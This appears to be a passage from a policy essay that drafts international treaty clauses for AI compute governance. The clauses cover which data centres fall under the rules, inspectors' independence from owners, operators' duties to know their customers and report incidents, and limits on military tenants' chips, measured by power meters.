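> These rules apply to every data centre above the agreed size, whoever owns it, if it is on a party's territory or if the party, or a company the party controls, operates it abroad.

Including private companies would answer the Soviet Union's complaint about the first American draft of the chemical weapons treaty. "Controls" should cover the power to choose a company's leaders or give them orders, as well as majority ownership. Otherwise Abu Dhabi could sell most of G42 and keep its influence over the company without being responsible for its foreign data centres.

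The regulator also has to be separate from the owner:

> The authority that inspects a data centre must not own, finance or manage it, or take orders from anyone who does. If no national authority meets this requirement, the international body carries out the inspections.

The Saudi crown prince is prime minister and also chairs Humain, so it is hard to see which Saudi office could qualify as an independent supervisor. The Saudi government might take offence at a clause that seemed aimed at it. But the clause would also bring international inspectors to some American sites, because the US Energy Department both owns and supervises national laboratories with large supercomputers.

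Operators need duties of their own, alongside the developers' duty to test their models:

> Anyone who runs a data centre or rents out its chips must know who is using them, keep records of large jobs, report serious incidents within 24 hours, and stop a job when the authority orders it.

This would bind both DataVolt and Nebius at Oxagon, so neither could leave the problem to the other. It would also let the authority make an operator shut down a published model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Records of a job's size, how long it ran and who paid for it would usually be enough to decide whether to look further, so the records needn't include what customers type.

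Military tenants are the hardest to write a rule for, because most AI laws leave them out. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that such exclusions recur across the countries it studied. Separate and often unpublished rules govern military AI, so outsiders can't tell a secret rule from no rule at all. An agreement could say:

A military or intelligence tenant must use a separate hall with its own power meter. The limits on training apply there too. The total number of chips in these halls may not exceed the agreed allowance.

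The allowance would have to be about 350 B300s for the whole country to rule out a training run of 10²⁵ operations within a year. Few armed forces with serious plans for AI would accept that. With a larger allowance, other governments would have to rely on the power meters or on sealed devices attached to the chips, and a government that refused those as well could train whatever it liked in its military data halls.
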